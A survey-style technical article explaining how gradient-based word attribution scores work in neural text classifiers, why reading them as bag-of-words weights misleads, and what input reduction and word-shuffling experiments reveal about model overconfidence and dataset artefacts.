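# Failures of Gradient-Based Word Attribution in Text Classifiers and the Bag-of-Words Assumption

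## How gradients score the words of a text

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative or online comments into toxic and harmless. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can work out why a particular review came out as negative by reading the millions of numbers inside a trained network. Word attribution methods try to explain one prediction at a time by giving every word in the text a score for its part in that prediction. Software usually shows the scores as a heatmap, with stronger colour on higher-scoring words.

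Many of these methods get their scores from gradients. A gradient measures how fast a function's output changes as each of its inputs changes, and neural network software can compute one quickly because training requires it. Gradient scores have done well in some comparisons, such as *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), where the gradient-based family of methods came out best overall across three tasks and three kinds of network. The scores are still in use. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, treats gradient methods as one of the two main families of attribution, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes a gradient score among its baselines on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with film-review sentiment as one of the tasks.

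Few modern classifiers simply add up one number per word, but a list of word scores looks like the weights of a model that does. When a heatmap is misleading, the cause may be the classifier, the approximation behind the scores, or a reader who treated the scores as weights. Telling these cases apart requires knowing exactly what each score measures.

### From words to probabilities

The classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each one in a table and replaces it with its word embedding, a vector of numbers that the network learned or adjusted during training. A text of n words becomes n vectors, x₁, …, xₙ. The layers of the network combine these vectors into one raw score for each class, the logit f(x₁, …, xₙ), and a last function turns logits into probabilities. With two classes, as in the experiments of Bastings, Ebert and colleagues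 (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, that function is the sigmoid:

p = σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of 5 gives about 0.993. With more than two classes, the softmax converts logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Words are discrete, so a classifier has no derivative with respect to a word. Gradient methods instead differentiate the classifier's output f with respect to each word's embedding, which is continuous. For word i, with embedding xᵢ, this gives the gradient gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, a vector with as many components as the embedding. The methods differ in how they reduce this vector to a single number.

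### Gradient norm, gradient × input and leave-one-out

The simplest choice is the gradient norm, the length of the vector:

gradient norm of word i = ‖gᵢ‖

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) borrowed the idea from image recognition and plotted the absolute value of every component. Later users mostly add up those absolute values (the L1 norm) or take the Euclidean length (the L2 norm). A large norm means that a small change to the embedding, in the most effective direction, would move the logit a lot. The norm has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the predicted class from one that counts against it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) left absolute-value maps out of its comparison for this reason.

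Gradient × input keeps the sign. It is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

gradient × input of word i = gᵢ · xᵢ

*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) derives this score by treating each word as a vector of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the dictionary. The embedding is then a matrix times that vector, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to the 1 is the dot product of the embedding and its gradient. The paper differentiates the training loss, whereas most later work differentiates the logit, and it uses the absolute value of the result. The formula in a 2021 review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, also drops the sign, so neither score shows whether a word counts for or against a class.

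Denil and colleagues used the scores to extract the most relevant sentences from film reviews. A separate Naïve Bayes classifier, trained on whole reviews, scored 82.84% on extracts containing a fifth of the sentences and 83.04% on the full texts, compared with 73.20% on sentences picked at random. This is decent evidence that the scores find informative sentences. But Naïve Bayes adds up evidence word by word, so the test shows little about how the original network combined evidence.

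Leave-one-out does without gradients. It deletes the word, runs the classifier again and takes the difference:

leave-one-out of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when a word is erased. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used the change in predicted probability. With both measures, a positive score means that removing the word lowers the model's confidence. Scores can also be negative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found that their network did better on "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which annotators had labelled as negative in sentiment, when they erased "revelatory".

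### The linear approximation

Gradient × input is an estimate of what happens when a word's embedding goes to zero. The derivation takes two lines. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the model near one input with its tangent plane:

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + h · ∇f(x)

Now let h change word i alone, by −xᵢ, so that its embedding becomes the zero vector. The approximation gives f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ f(x) − gᵢ · xᵢ, and therefore

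gᵢ · xᵢ ≈ f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes gradient × input as a simulation of removing a word. Gradient × input is faster than leave-one-out, which needs a separate run of the model for every word, because one forward and one backward pass score all the words. Feng and colleagues report that in their experiments the approximation selected the same words to remove as leave-one-out.

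That agreement is an empirical result, and nothing in the derivation promises it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that explanations from the tangent plane are faithful to the model only in a tiny region around the input. Moving an embedding all the way to zero is a step as long as the embedding itself. Ancona and colleagues give an identity that shows what gets lost. The true effect of zeroing one input equals the input times the average of its derivative along the way from zero to its actual value:

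f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ as xᵢ grows from 0 to its full value)

Gradient × input uses the derivative at the end of that path and ignores the rest. If the derivative stays constant the two sides agree, and if it varies they can be far apart. (Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), also averages along a path, but one on which all the words change together.)

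Zeroing a word's embedding also differs from deleting the word. A zeroed word keeps its place in the sentence, while deletion shortens the text and moves every later word one position earlier. The zero vector is also generally not the embedding of any word in the vocabulary. Even a perfect estimate of zeroing's effect can therefore differ from the leave-one-out score.

The gradient norm can disagree sharply with the signed score because it measures sensitivity to small changes in the input rather than estimating the effect of removing a word. Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local attribution and its product with the input a global one. They illustrate the difference with a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment has the larger effect per unit. But if the investor puts 100 into the first and 5 into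 the second, the contributions are 105 and 50, so the first contributes more.

Bastings and colleagues show a similar case with words, using a film-review sentence and a classifier built on BERT, an early and widely used Transformer (the architecture behind current language models). The token "eastwood" has the highest gradient norm in the sentence but ranks lowest by both gradient × input and LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate actors' names with good reviews would find support in the gradient norm heatmap but not in the other two.

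Users also have to choose which output to differentiate. For a two-class model, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is the same for every word in a text, so it doesn't change their ranking, but at p = 0.99 it makes every score about a hundred times smaller than the score from the logit. With three or more classes, the probability depends on all the logits, and the ranking can change. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes a contrastive variant that differentiates the gap between two logits to examine, for example, why a language model preferred "has" to "have".

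Li, Chen and colleagues found limits of the linear approximation in the same paper that popularised it for text. They gave the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" to a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. The network correctly classified it as very negative, but its gradients were large on "the plot is interesting" and close to zero on "I hate the movie". The same network confidently classified the second clause as positive when given it alone, so the words with small gradients had evidently decided the result. The researchers concluded that first derivatives are a rough approximation that may not handle highly non-linear cases. A year later, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote that the method rests on the "overly strong assumption" that the decision score is a linear combination of the inputs. Reading a gradient as an input's contribution to the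 score requires that assumption, but computing the gradient requires only that the model is smooth.

### Three meanings of "bag of words"

People often say that this reading treats the classifier as a bag of words. The phrase covers at least three properties, and a model can have some without the others.

A model is order-blind if its output stays the same however the words are rearranged. This is the literal sense of "bag of words", since a bag holds its contents in no particular order.

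A model is additive if its output is a constant plus one number per word, where each word's number does not depend on which other words are present. A heatmap seems to display an additive model.

A model is locally linear if a tangent plane approximates it well near a given input. Any smooth network has this property close enough to the input, so finding it in a classifier is unsurprising. Classifiers differ in how far the input can move before the approximation becomes inaccurate.

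A model with position weights can be additive and still depend on word order. One example is f = b + Σ aᵢ(w · xᵢ), where the first word of the text counts double (a₁ = 2) and every other word counts once. Each word's contribution depends only on the word and its position, but swapping the first two words usually changes the output. Gradient × input gives aᵢ(w · xᵢ), which is exactly the word's contribution. The gradient norm is |aᵢ|‖w‖, so it ranks words by position alone. Deleting the first word moves the second into first position, where it counts double, so leave-one-out disagrees with gradient × input even though the model is additive.

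For the opposite case, a non-linear function of word counts will do. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use a toy recogniser of study rooms:

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula was meant for images, but it works as well for a classifier that checks which words occur in a text. Such a classifier ignores word order, but it is not additive, because the last term is an interaction, a joint effect that no word has by itself. With all three words present, the output is 5. Gradient × input gives 5 to "book", 2 to "desk" and 2 to "lamp". Each score is exactly the drop in output when that word alone is removed, but the scores sum to 9, almost twice the actual output.

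Gradient × input scores also depend on where the gradient is taken. In Deng and colleagues' scheme, the scores include only the independent effects of words, not their interactions, because the scheme expands the model around a reference input. In this example, the reference input is the text with all three words absent, where the gradient is 3 for "book" and 0 for the other two. Users normally take the gradient at the text itself, where the scores do include the interaction, counted once for each word involved.

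Readers make the bag-of-words assumption when they interpret word scores as if the classifier ignored word order and added up a separate contribution from each word. The classifier being approximately linear near a given input doesn't justify either belief.

### The classifier for which the scores are exact

The assumption does hold for one familiar model, which adds up the embeddings and applies a single vector of weights w:

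f = b + Σ w · xᵢ

When the logit is w · Σxᵢ + b, the gradient with respect to every embedding is w, so gradient × input is exactly w · xᵢ. Setting the embedding to zero lowers the logit by that amount, and so does deleting the word, since both remove the same term from the sum. The word scores and the constant b add up to the logit, so a heatmap of the scores can be read as a list of the words' weights.

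The gradient norm fails even in this case, because it equals ‖w‖ for every word and so gives "superb" and "the" the same score. This is consistent with the textbook fact that a linear model's gradients are its coefficients, which is the starting point of *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016). The coefficients depend on what the inputs are. If the inputs record which words are present, each word has its own coefficient, here w · xᵢ. If the inputs are embeddings, all words share the gradient w and differ only in their embeddings xᵢ. The dot product w · xᵢ includes that difference, while the gradient norm omits it.

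The scores are exact only relative to a zero embedding. If we add the same vector v to every embedding and lower b by n(w · v), the model's output stays the same for every text of n words, but each word's score changes by w · v. The differences between words' scores stay the same, but the sign of a score can change.

### The classifier that averages

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, built a network that sits between the linear model and the order-sensitive ones. Their deep averaging network takes the mean m of the word embeddings, passes it through several non-linear layers and classifies the result. Writing F for everything after the averaging step:

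f = F(m), with m = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

The mean does not depend on order, so the model is order-blind by construction. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to each embedding is

gᵢ = ∇F(m)/n

which is the same vector for every word. The gradient norm therefore ranks nothing. A flat map of gradient norms might suggest that the network ignores its input or that the method has broken, and both conclusions would be wrong. The network responds to the words only through their mean, and a nudge of a given size and direction moves the mean equally far whichever word receives it.

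Gradient × input still separates the words, because it multiplies the shared gradient by each word's own embedding. For every text, a word's score equals the drop in output when its embedding is set to zero only if F is linear, apart from a constant. The following example shows how large the error can be when F is not linear. Let embeddings be single numbers, with 3 for "superb" and 1 for "decent", and let F(m) = m². The text "superb decent" then has mean embedding m = 2 and output 4.

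| Score | "superb" | "decent" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 2 |
| Effect of setting the embedding to zero | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| Leave-one-out (deleting the word) | 3 | −5 |

The linear approximation overstates the effect of zeroing both words but ranks them correctly. Leave-one-out reverses the sign for "decent", because deleting a mildly positive word from a strongly positive text raises the average of the remaining words. This happens even when F is linear. If F(m) = u · m + b, the leave-one-out score of a word is u · (xᵢ − m)/(n − 1), which compares the word with the average of its own text. Leave-one-out and gradient × input therefore measure different things, and a disagreement between them need not mean that either is wrong. Deletion is arguably the more natural test for this network, since Iyyer and colleagues trained it by dropping random words and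 averaging the rest.

How non-linear F is depends on the trained model. With no layers between the mean and the output, F is linear, and this shallow version reached 83.6% on a standard test of positive and negative film-review sentences. The deep version reached 86.3%, so the extra layers help somewhat. But Hechtlinger trained a different order-blind network, which passes a list of the words that occur through two hidden layers, and found that its decisions were almost linear. He averaged its gradients over 25,000 test reviews, used the averages as fixed word weights, and got the same label as the full network on 24,907 of them (99.6%). Matching labels is a weaker result than matching logits, but it shows that a network that can model interactions may hardly use them, so its architecture alone doesn't establish whether additive scores describe it well.

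A model that ignores word order can still capture interactions between words. A non-linear F could in principle learn that "not" and "bad" are positive together, but Iyyer and colleagues' network had not. When given one word at a time, it treated "not" as strongly negative, and it labelled "the movie was not bad" negative.

Feng and colleagues, whose paper is best known for cutting inputs down to a word or two without changing the model's answer, warn that a heatmap itself suggests the prediction came from a weighted combination of words, as in a linear model. They write that this is untrue unless the model takes a weighted sum, and give the deep averaging network as an example of one that does. That example only partly fits, because the network takes an equally weighted sum of embeddings at its first step, but the layers after it can make one word's effect depend on the others. The warning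 applies more strongly to networks that combine words non-linearly from the start, where a small change to the text can change the heatmap without changing the prediction. The paper lists "interpretation beyond bag-of-word heatmap" as a direction for future work.

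## Questions and hypotheses cut down to one or two words

Feng and colleagues studied the lowest-scoring words in a heatmap, although most readers look at the highest-scoring ones. They deleted these words and checked whether the model's answer changed. In an additive model, deleting the least important words one at a time would leave the most important ones. In their experiments, these deletions often left one or two words that made no sense to human readers, but the model kept its original answer, sometimes with more confidence.

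### How input reduction works

The researchers named the procedure input reduction. At each step, it runs the model on the current text and scores the remaining words by gradient × input, calculated on the probability of the predicted class. It then deletes the word with the lowest score. The procedure stops when another deletion would change the prediction. To find the shortest possible inputs, the researchers added a beam search, which follows several deletion orders in parallel and can delete any of the five lowest-scoring words. The procedure never uses the correct label. It preserves every prediction, right or wrong, so the model is exactly as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the originals.

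They tried this on three tasks in which the model receives two inputs, and shortened only one of them. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the model answers a question by selecting a passage from a given paragraph, and they shortened the question. In SNLI, the model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label), and they shortened the hypothesis. In VQA, the model answers a question about an image, and they shortened the question. The three networks (DrQA, BiMPM, and Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer) all process words with recurrent layers, and none was a pretrained language model. DrQA is not usually called a text classifier, but it finds the start and end of an answer with two classifiers over the words of the paragraph, so the same scores apply.

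In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, but Tesla uses the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. DrQA correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to "did", DrQA gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Model confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI but rose on VQA.

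### What people made of the reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues tested whether the leftover words justified the answers, using 200 examples per task that the model had got right. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. The researchers also asked workers to choose between each reduced input and a version of the same length with words deleted at random.

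| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Reduced version preferred to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

The SQuAD result is the clearest. Human F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, fell by almost 49 points, while the model's answers stayed the same by construction. Except on VQA, workers had little or no preference for the reduced versions over versions with words deleted at random, and for entailment they preferred the random ones.

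The SNLI results are more mixed. Workers' accuracy barely fell on neutral pairs and fell by less than 16 points on contradictions. The average over the three labels is about 47%, compared with 33% for guessing. This could be partly because workers answered "neutral" or "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis gave them too little information, which would raise those two scores and lower the one for entailment. But some of the reduced hypotheses are sensible. For a premise about a man adjusting dials with his mouth open, the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" became "sleeping", and the model still chose contradiction. For a premise about a man in a black shirt, "the man is wearing a blue shirt" became "blue". Most people would probably agree with the model on both. The paper's claim that reduced examples lack the information to support any label fits "did" much better than it fits these two hypotheses.

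### The "Broncos" question

The paper shows one full sequence of deletions. The passage says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the first word deleted is "Broncos", which has the lowest gradient score. Without it, the question could be about either team, but the model still answered "Stanford University", with a confidence of about 0.9 for both the start and the end of the answer. Its confidence stayed at that level through four more deletions, which reduced the question to "Where did practice Super?". The confidence dropped, to 0.40 and 0.50, only when "Where" was also deleted, and the answer still didn't change.

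The linear approximation does not seem to explain why "Broncos" scored so low, because leave-one-out picked the same words in these experiments. The procedure also reruns the model after every deletion, so the answer "Stanford University" to a question that names no team comes from the model itself. A poor approximation could change which words survive, but not how the model answers the question that remains.

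Feng and colleagues note that leave-one-out would also fail to highlight "Broncos". They consider this a failure of the model, not of the explanation method. On this view the low score is faithful, since the word made almost no difference to the model's confidence. A reader may expect the heatmap to highlight "Broncos" because the word matters to the question, but the network barely relies on it.

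### Overconfidence

A network can be very confident in its answer to a question like "did". Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to networks' overconfidence on inputs unlike their training data. Standard training (maximum likelihood) rewards a network for giving high probability to the correct label of each training example, but it does not reward low confidence on gibberish. DrQA also has to divide its probability among stretches of the paragraph, with no option for "this question has no answer". Feng and colleagues compare reduced inputs to the "rubbish examples" in image recognition, such as pure noise that a network confidently assigns to some class.

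They tested whether overfitting, a common cause of overconfidence, was responsible by running input reduction on versions of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data. Earlier versions gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have helped. They also argue that the usual fix for overconfidence, rescaling all of a model's probabilities by one fitted number, would not correct it on particular inputs.

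Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) tested this explanation two years later on two pretrained Transformers, BERT and XLNet, in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, had found that such models detect unusual inputs better than earlier networks, many of which were worse than chance. If overconfidence on unusual inputs caused the short reductions, pretrained models should need longer questions or lose confidence as words are removed. Longpre, Lu and DuBois found neither effect. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet, and BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases.

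Their conclusion that poor confidence estimates do not explain the phenomenon seems too strong. A model can be better than older networks at spotting unusual inputs on average and still be bad at spotting one-word questions, and the 85% figure looks like exactly the behaviour that Feng and colleagues described. The result does show that pretraining alone doesn't fix the problem.

Whether the model is overconfident on reduced inputs depends on what "overconfident" means. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. On reduced inputs the model is right exactly as often as on the originals, so similar confidence is just as well calibrated in this narrow sense. That holds only because the search discards every deletion that changes the answer. When Longpre and colleagues randomly shortened SQuAD questions to the same lengths, BERT's F1 fell from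 87.74 to 26.42. People given randomly shortened questions scored 26.5 on a sample of 100. So BERT usually does need the missing words, and input reduction finds the unusual short versions for which it doesn't.

### Clues in the data

A competing explanation is that the datasets contain artefacts, meaning accidental patterns that give away the answer. SNLI has them. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a Naïve Bayes classifier, which only adds up evidence from single words, reached 64% accuracy using the hypotheses alone, and BERT reached 72%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only hypotheses. A network trained on such data could learn to answer from one word, and it would be right often enough that training would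 not remove this behaviour.

Feng and colleagues knew of this work but still mainly blamed poor uncertainty estimates. They correctly point out that the artefact studies train models without the premise, whereas input reduction shortens the hypothesis only at test time. But a network trained on full pairs can learn the same words that give away the label.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" reports a result that arguably supports the view that models learn artefacts of the dataset. When a network with a different architecture was given fifty reduced SNLI hypotheses per label, produced with BiMPM, it gave the same answer as BiMPM 81.3% of the time. If the reduced inputs exploited random quirks of one network, agreement should have been closer to a third, the rate expected by chance. Two networks would agree much more often if they had learned the same patterns from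 the same dataset, but also if they both sensibly read "sleeping" as incompatible with adjusting dials. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, and it lacks a control with randomly shortened hypotheses.

Longpre and colleagues got closer to separating them by training BERT on different question-answering datasets. They measured the overlap between two reduced questions as the share of all their words that occur in both. Questions reduced by two models trained on SQuAD from different random starting points overlapped by 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random deletions. When one model was trained on SQuAD and the other on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, their reduced SQuAD questions still overlapped by 41.1%. Reduced questions also worked partly across datasets. When a model answered questions reduced by a model trained on a different dataset, its scores were on average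 46.6% of the way from those on random deletions to those on full questions.

The researchers argue that artefacts of a single dataset would not carry over like this, so the surviving words may contain useful information that people cannot see. This is good evidence against quirks peculiar to SQuAD, but weaker evidence against patterns that the datasets share, such as every question having an answer in the accompanying text. The overlap also varies a lot. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, the SQuAD-trained model overlapped with the SearchQA-trained one by 11.9%, barely above the 9.6% for random deletions.

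Artefacts and overconfidence are compatible explanations. A give-away word can explain which answer the model chooses, while training that never penalises confidence on fragments can explain why it remains confident. Both probably apply to SNLI. For questions reduced to words like "did", the accompanying paragraph may partly explain the answer. Longpre and colleagues found that 40% of reduced SQuAD questions were completely empty, so the model could produce its answer from the paragraph alone.

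### Training the model to be unsure

If the trouble is that nothing in training rewards uncertainty, one remedy is to add a reward for it. Feng and colleagues reduced every training example and then fine-tuned the models to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum runs over normal examples x and rewards a high probability for the correct label y. The second runs over the reduced examples x̃. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The constant λ balances the two sums.

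| Dataset | Reduced length before | Reduced length after | Model accuracy before | Model accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on normal inputs, and the reduced inputs became longer. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Longer reductions alone would be weak evidence, since the fine-tuning directly penalises confidence on short ones, but human scores on the reduced inputs mostly improved too. They rose from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. On SNLI, they rose slightly for entailment (27.66 to 32.37) and contradiction (60.60 to 63.90) but fell for neutral pairs (52.66 to 50.50).

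As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths. This neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer. The remedy therefore seems to require training on the particular fragments that input reduction finds, rather than just training for low confidence on short inputs in general.

A penalty that makes a model's reductions more readable doesn't necessarily make the model more reliable on other inputs. Longpre and colleagues applied a similar penalty to BERT, and people could then answer 43.5% of its reduced SQuAD questions exactly, up from 32.0%. But averaged over training on six datasets, F1 fell by 2.7 points on questions from other datasets and by 0.6 on a set of deliberately misleading SQuAD paragraphs. The effects varied, and the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1 points on the misleading paragraphs.

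### What a surviving word shows

Some researchers have used input reduction itself as an explanation method. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applies it to BERT sentiment classifiers and treats the remaining words as the most important ones, while noting that this requires meaningful confidence values on unseen inputs. This interpretation would be correct for an additive model. Suppose such a model has two classes and predicts the positive one when its logit is above 0. Each word's contribution stays fixed as other words are removed, so input reduction on a positive text first removes the words with negative contributions, which raises the model's confidence, and then removes those with positive contributions, smallest first. The remaining words are therefore the highest-scoring words in the original heatmap.

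The rise in confidence in the Tesla example is not strange, because an additive model also becomes more confident whenever words that count against the answer are removed. But in an additive model, the words left at the end could not be ones that scored low in the original text. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining words are often not the ones that explanation methods mark as important. In their networks, a word's score can change sharply when another word is removed. These changes in score, rather than the shortness of the remaining text, are evidence against the additive reading.

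The surviving words alone show very little about how a model combines words. Take the study-room recogniser from the previous section, f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, and suppose it labels a text "study room" when f is above 1. For the text "book desk lamp", the words' scores are 5, 2 and 2. Deleting "lamp" lowers f from 5 to 3 and the score of "desk" from 2 to 0. Deleting "desk" then leaves f at 3, so only "book" remains. An additive model with f = 3·book would leave the same word. The reduced text cannot show the recogniser's interaction, because a single word has no other word to interact with and no word order.

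The remaining words are therefore enough for the prediction, given the unchanged paragraph, premise or image. This doesn't show that the model added up the words in the full question or hypothesis, ignored their order, or was unaffected by the deleted words when they were present.

### Newer models

The finding clearly also holds for pretrained Transformers. Besides the results from Longpre and colleagues, *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, often kept its predictions with very high probability on texts altered until they were meaningless. The evidence for large language models is less direct.

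The closest experiment is in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), by Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues. They deleted tokens from ordinary English text for as long as the model's continuation stayed exactly the same, testing each deletion by running the model instead of using a gradient approximation. With Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, they could delete 61% of the tokens on average, and many prompts ended up as lists of disconnected words. An OLMo model trained to follow instructions tolerated slightly fewer deletions, about 21 tokens out of 40. The test is stricter than Feng and colleagues' in one respect, because the model has to reproduce a whole phrase instead of a label. This may be why about fifteen tokens usually remained instead of one or two. Shuffling the remaining tokens changed the continuation almost completely, so the model was still using word order and not treating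 the prompt as a bag of words.

Larger models may tolerate even more deletion. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts containing worked examples could lose an average of 65.3% of their characters, and 85.8% with Llama-3.3-70B, without changing the content of the output. But worked examples repeat one another, so much of the deleted text may have been unnecessary, unlike "Broncos".

Models do much worse when words are deleted without a search for a shorter input that preserves the answer. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed words by part of speech from questions for eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing only small words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions already lowered accuracy, and accuracy collapsed at the strictest levels, which kept little more than nouns and numbers. The strictest level also limited answers to 20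 tokens, which must account for some of the drop. These results agree with BERT's poor results on randomly shortened questions. A model can fail on most shortened inputs and still give its original answer on a few. None of these experiments combines a search for the shortest sufficient input with a test on human readers, so it remains open whether today's largest models would answer the one-word question "did" as confidently as DrQA.

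Current models still answer questions that lack necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should, and its title states that reasoning models "fail on unanswerable questions". In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), underspecified questions were the hardest category for every model tested. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models can score above chance on multiple-choice tests with the question removed, so the data still contains clues to the answers.

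The overconfidence explanation may need some revision for these models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. The method in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses such internal signals, without any fine-tuning, to decide when a model should ask for clarification, and it performs nearly as well as a system that is told which questions are incomplete. Feng and colleagues assumed that their networks had no good estimate of uncertainty and had to learn one. Newer models seem to have some of that information already, but their answers don't reflect it.

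## Classifiers that give the same answer when the words are shuffled

Input reduction deletes words, so it reveals little about how a model treats the order of words in a full text. Shuffling changes only the order. It needs no gradients, because the researcher just runs the classifier again on the shuffled text. Most shuffling experiments measure how often the predicted label stays the same. This is weaker evidence than showing that the model ignores word order, because the logit can change a good deal without changing the label.

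### Shuffling one sentence

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) ran this test on classifiers built from three related Transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The researchers shuffled the words of one sentence per example and left any other text unchanged. They used only examples the model had classified correctly, with equal numbers for the two labels, so accuracy is 100% before shuffling and chance is 50%. The table gives averages over the three kinds of model, and the results for full shuffles are also averaged over ten random orders.

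| Task | What the model decides | Still correct, all words shuffled | Still correct, two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.69% | 71.75% |
| RTE | Does the text entail the hypothesis? | 75.69% | 85.86% |
| QQP | Are the two questions duplicates? | 83.19% | 86.90% |
| MRPC | Are the two sentences paraphrases? | 83.89% | 96.51% |
| SST-2 | Is the sentence positive or negative? | 84.04% | 97.78% |
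| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.42% | 94.31% |

Outside CoLA, the models' confidence fell by only about 2% when the words were shuffled. One QNLI model accepted a passage about Phillips managing the Apollo programme as an answer to both "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?" (score 0.96) and "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" (score 0.99).

CoLA is a useful control because a scrambled sentence is ungrammatical, and the models correctly changed their answers. The same pretrained networks can therefore detect word order when a task requires it, so their insensitivity to it on the other tasks must come from what they learned from those tasks.

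The survival rates overstate the models' indifference to word order. On the tasks that compare two texts, "not a duplicate" or "not entailed" is a sensible answer to gibberish, and Pham and colleagues count it as a way of rejecting the input. Half of the examples already have that label, so a model that rejected every shuffled text would still have a survival rate of 50%. If p% of all answers survive, the survival rate among positive examples is at least (2p − 100)%. This minimum is 51% for RTE, 66% for QQP and 79% for QNLI, still far above the 0% of a model that rejects gibberish.

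### What word scores added to the diagnosis

Pham and colleagues next tested whether individual words mattered less when the words around them were shuffled. For each task, they computed LIME scores on 100 examples that a RoBERTa classifier still labeled correctly after each of five different shuffles. The average size of a word's score fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, but changed by only 0.008 on the other four tasks. They concluded that on those four tasks, a word contributes almost the same amount regardless of the words around it. But they had selected examples where shuffling didn't change the label, and the average size can stay the same even when the scores of individual words change.

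Shuffling can affect word scores even when it does not affect accuracy. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares Transformers trained on a set of sentences with Transformers trained on shuffled copies of them. All the models reached 100% accuracy. Across retrained models, the word scores were almost perfectly stable for the ordered sentences, but their stability was significantly different for nearly all the shuffled ones.

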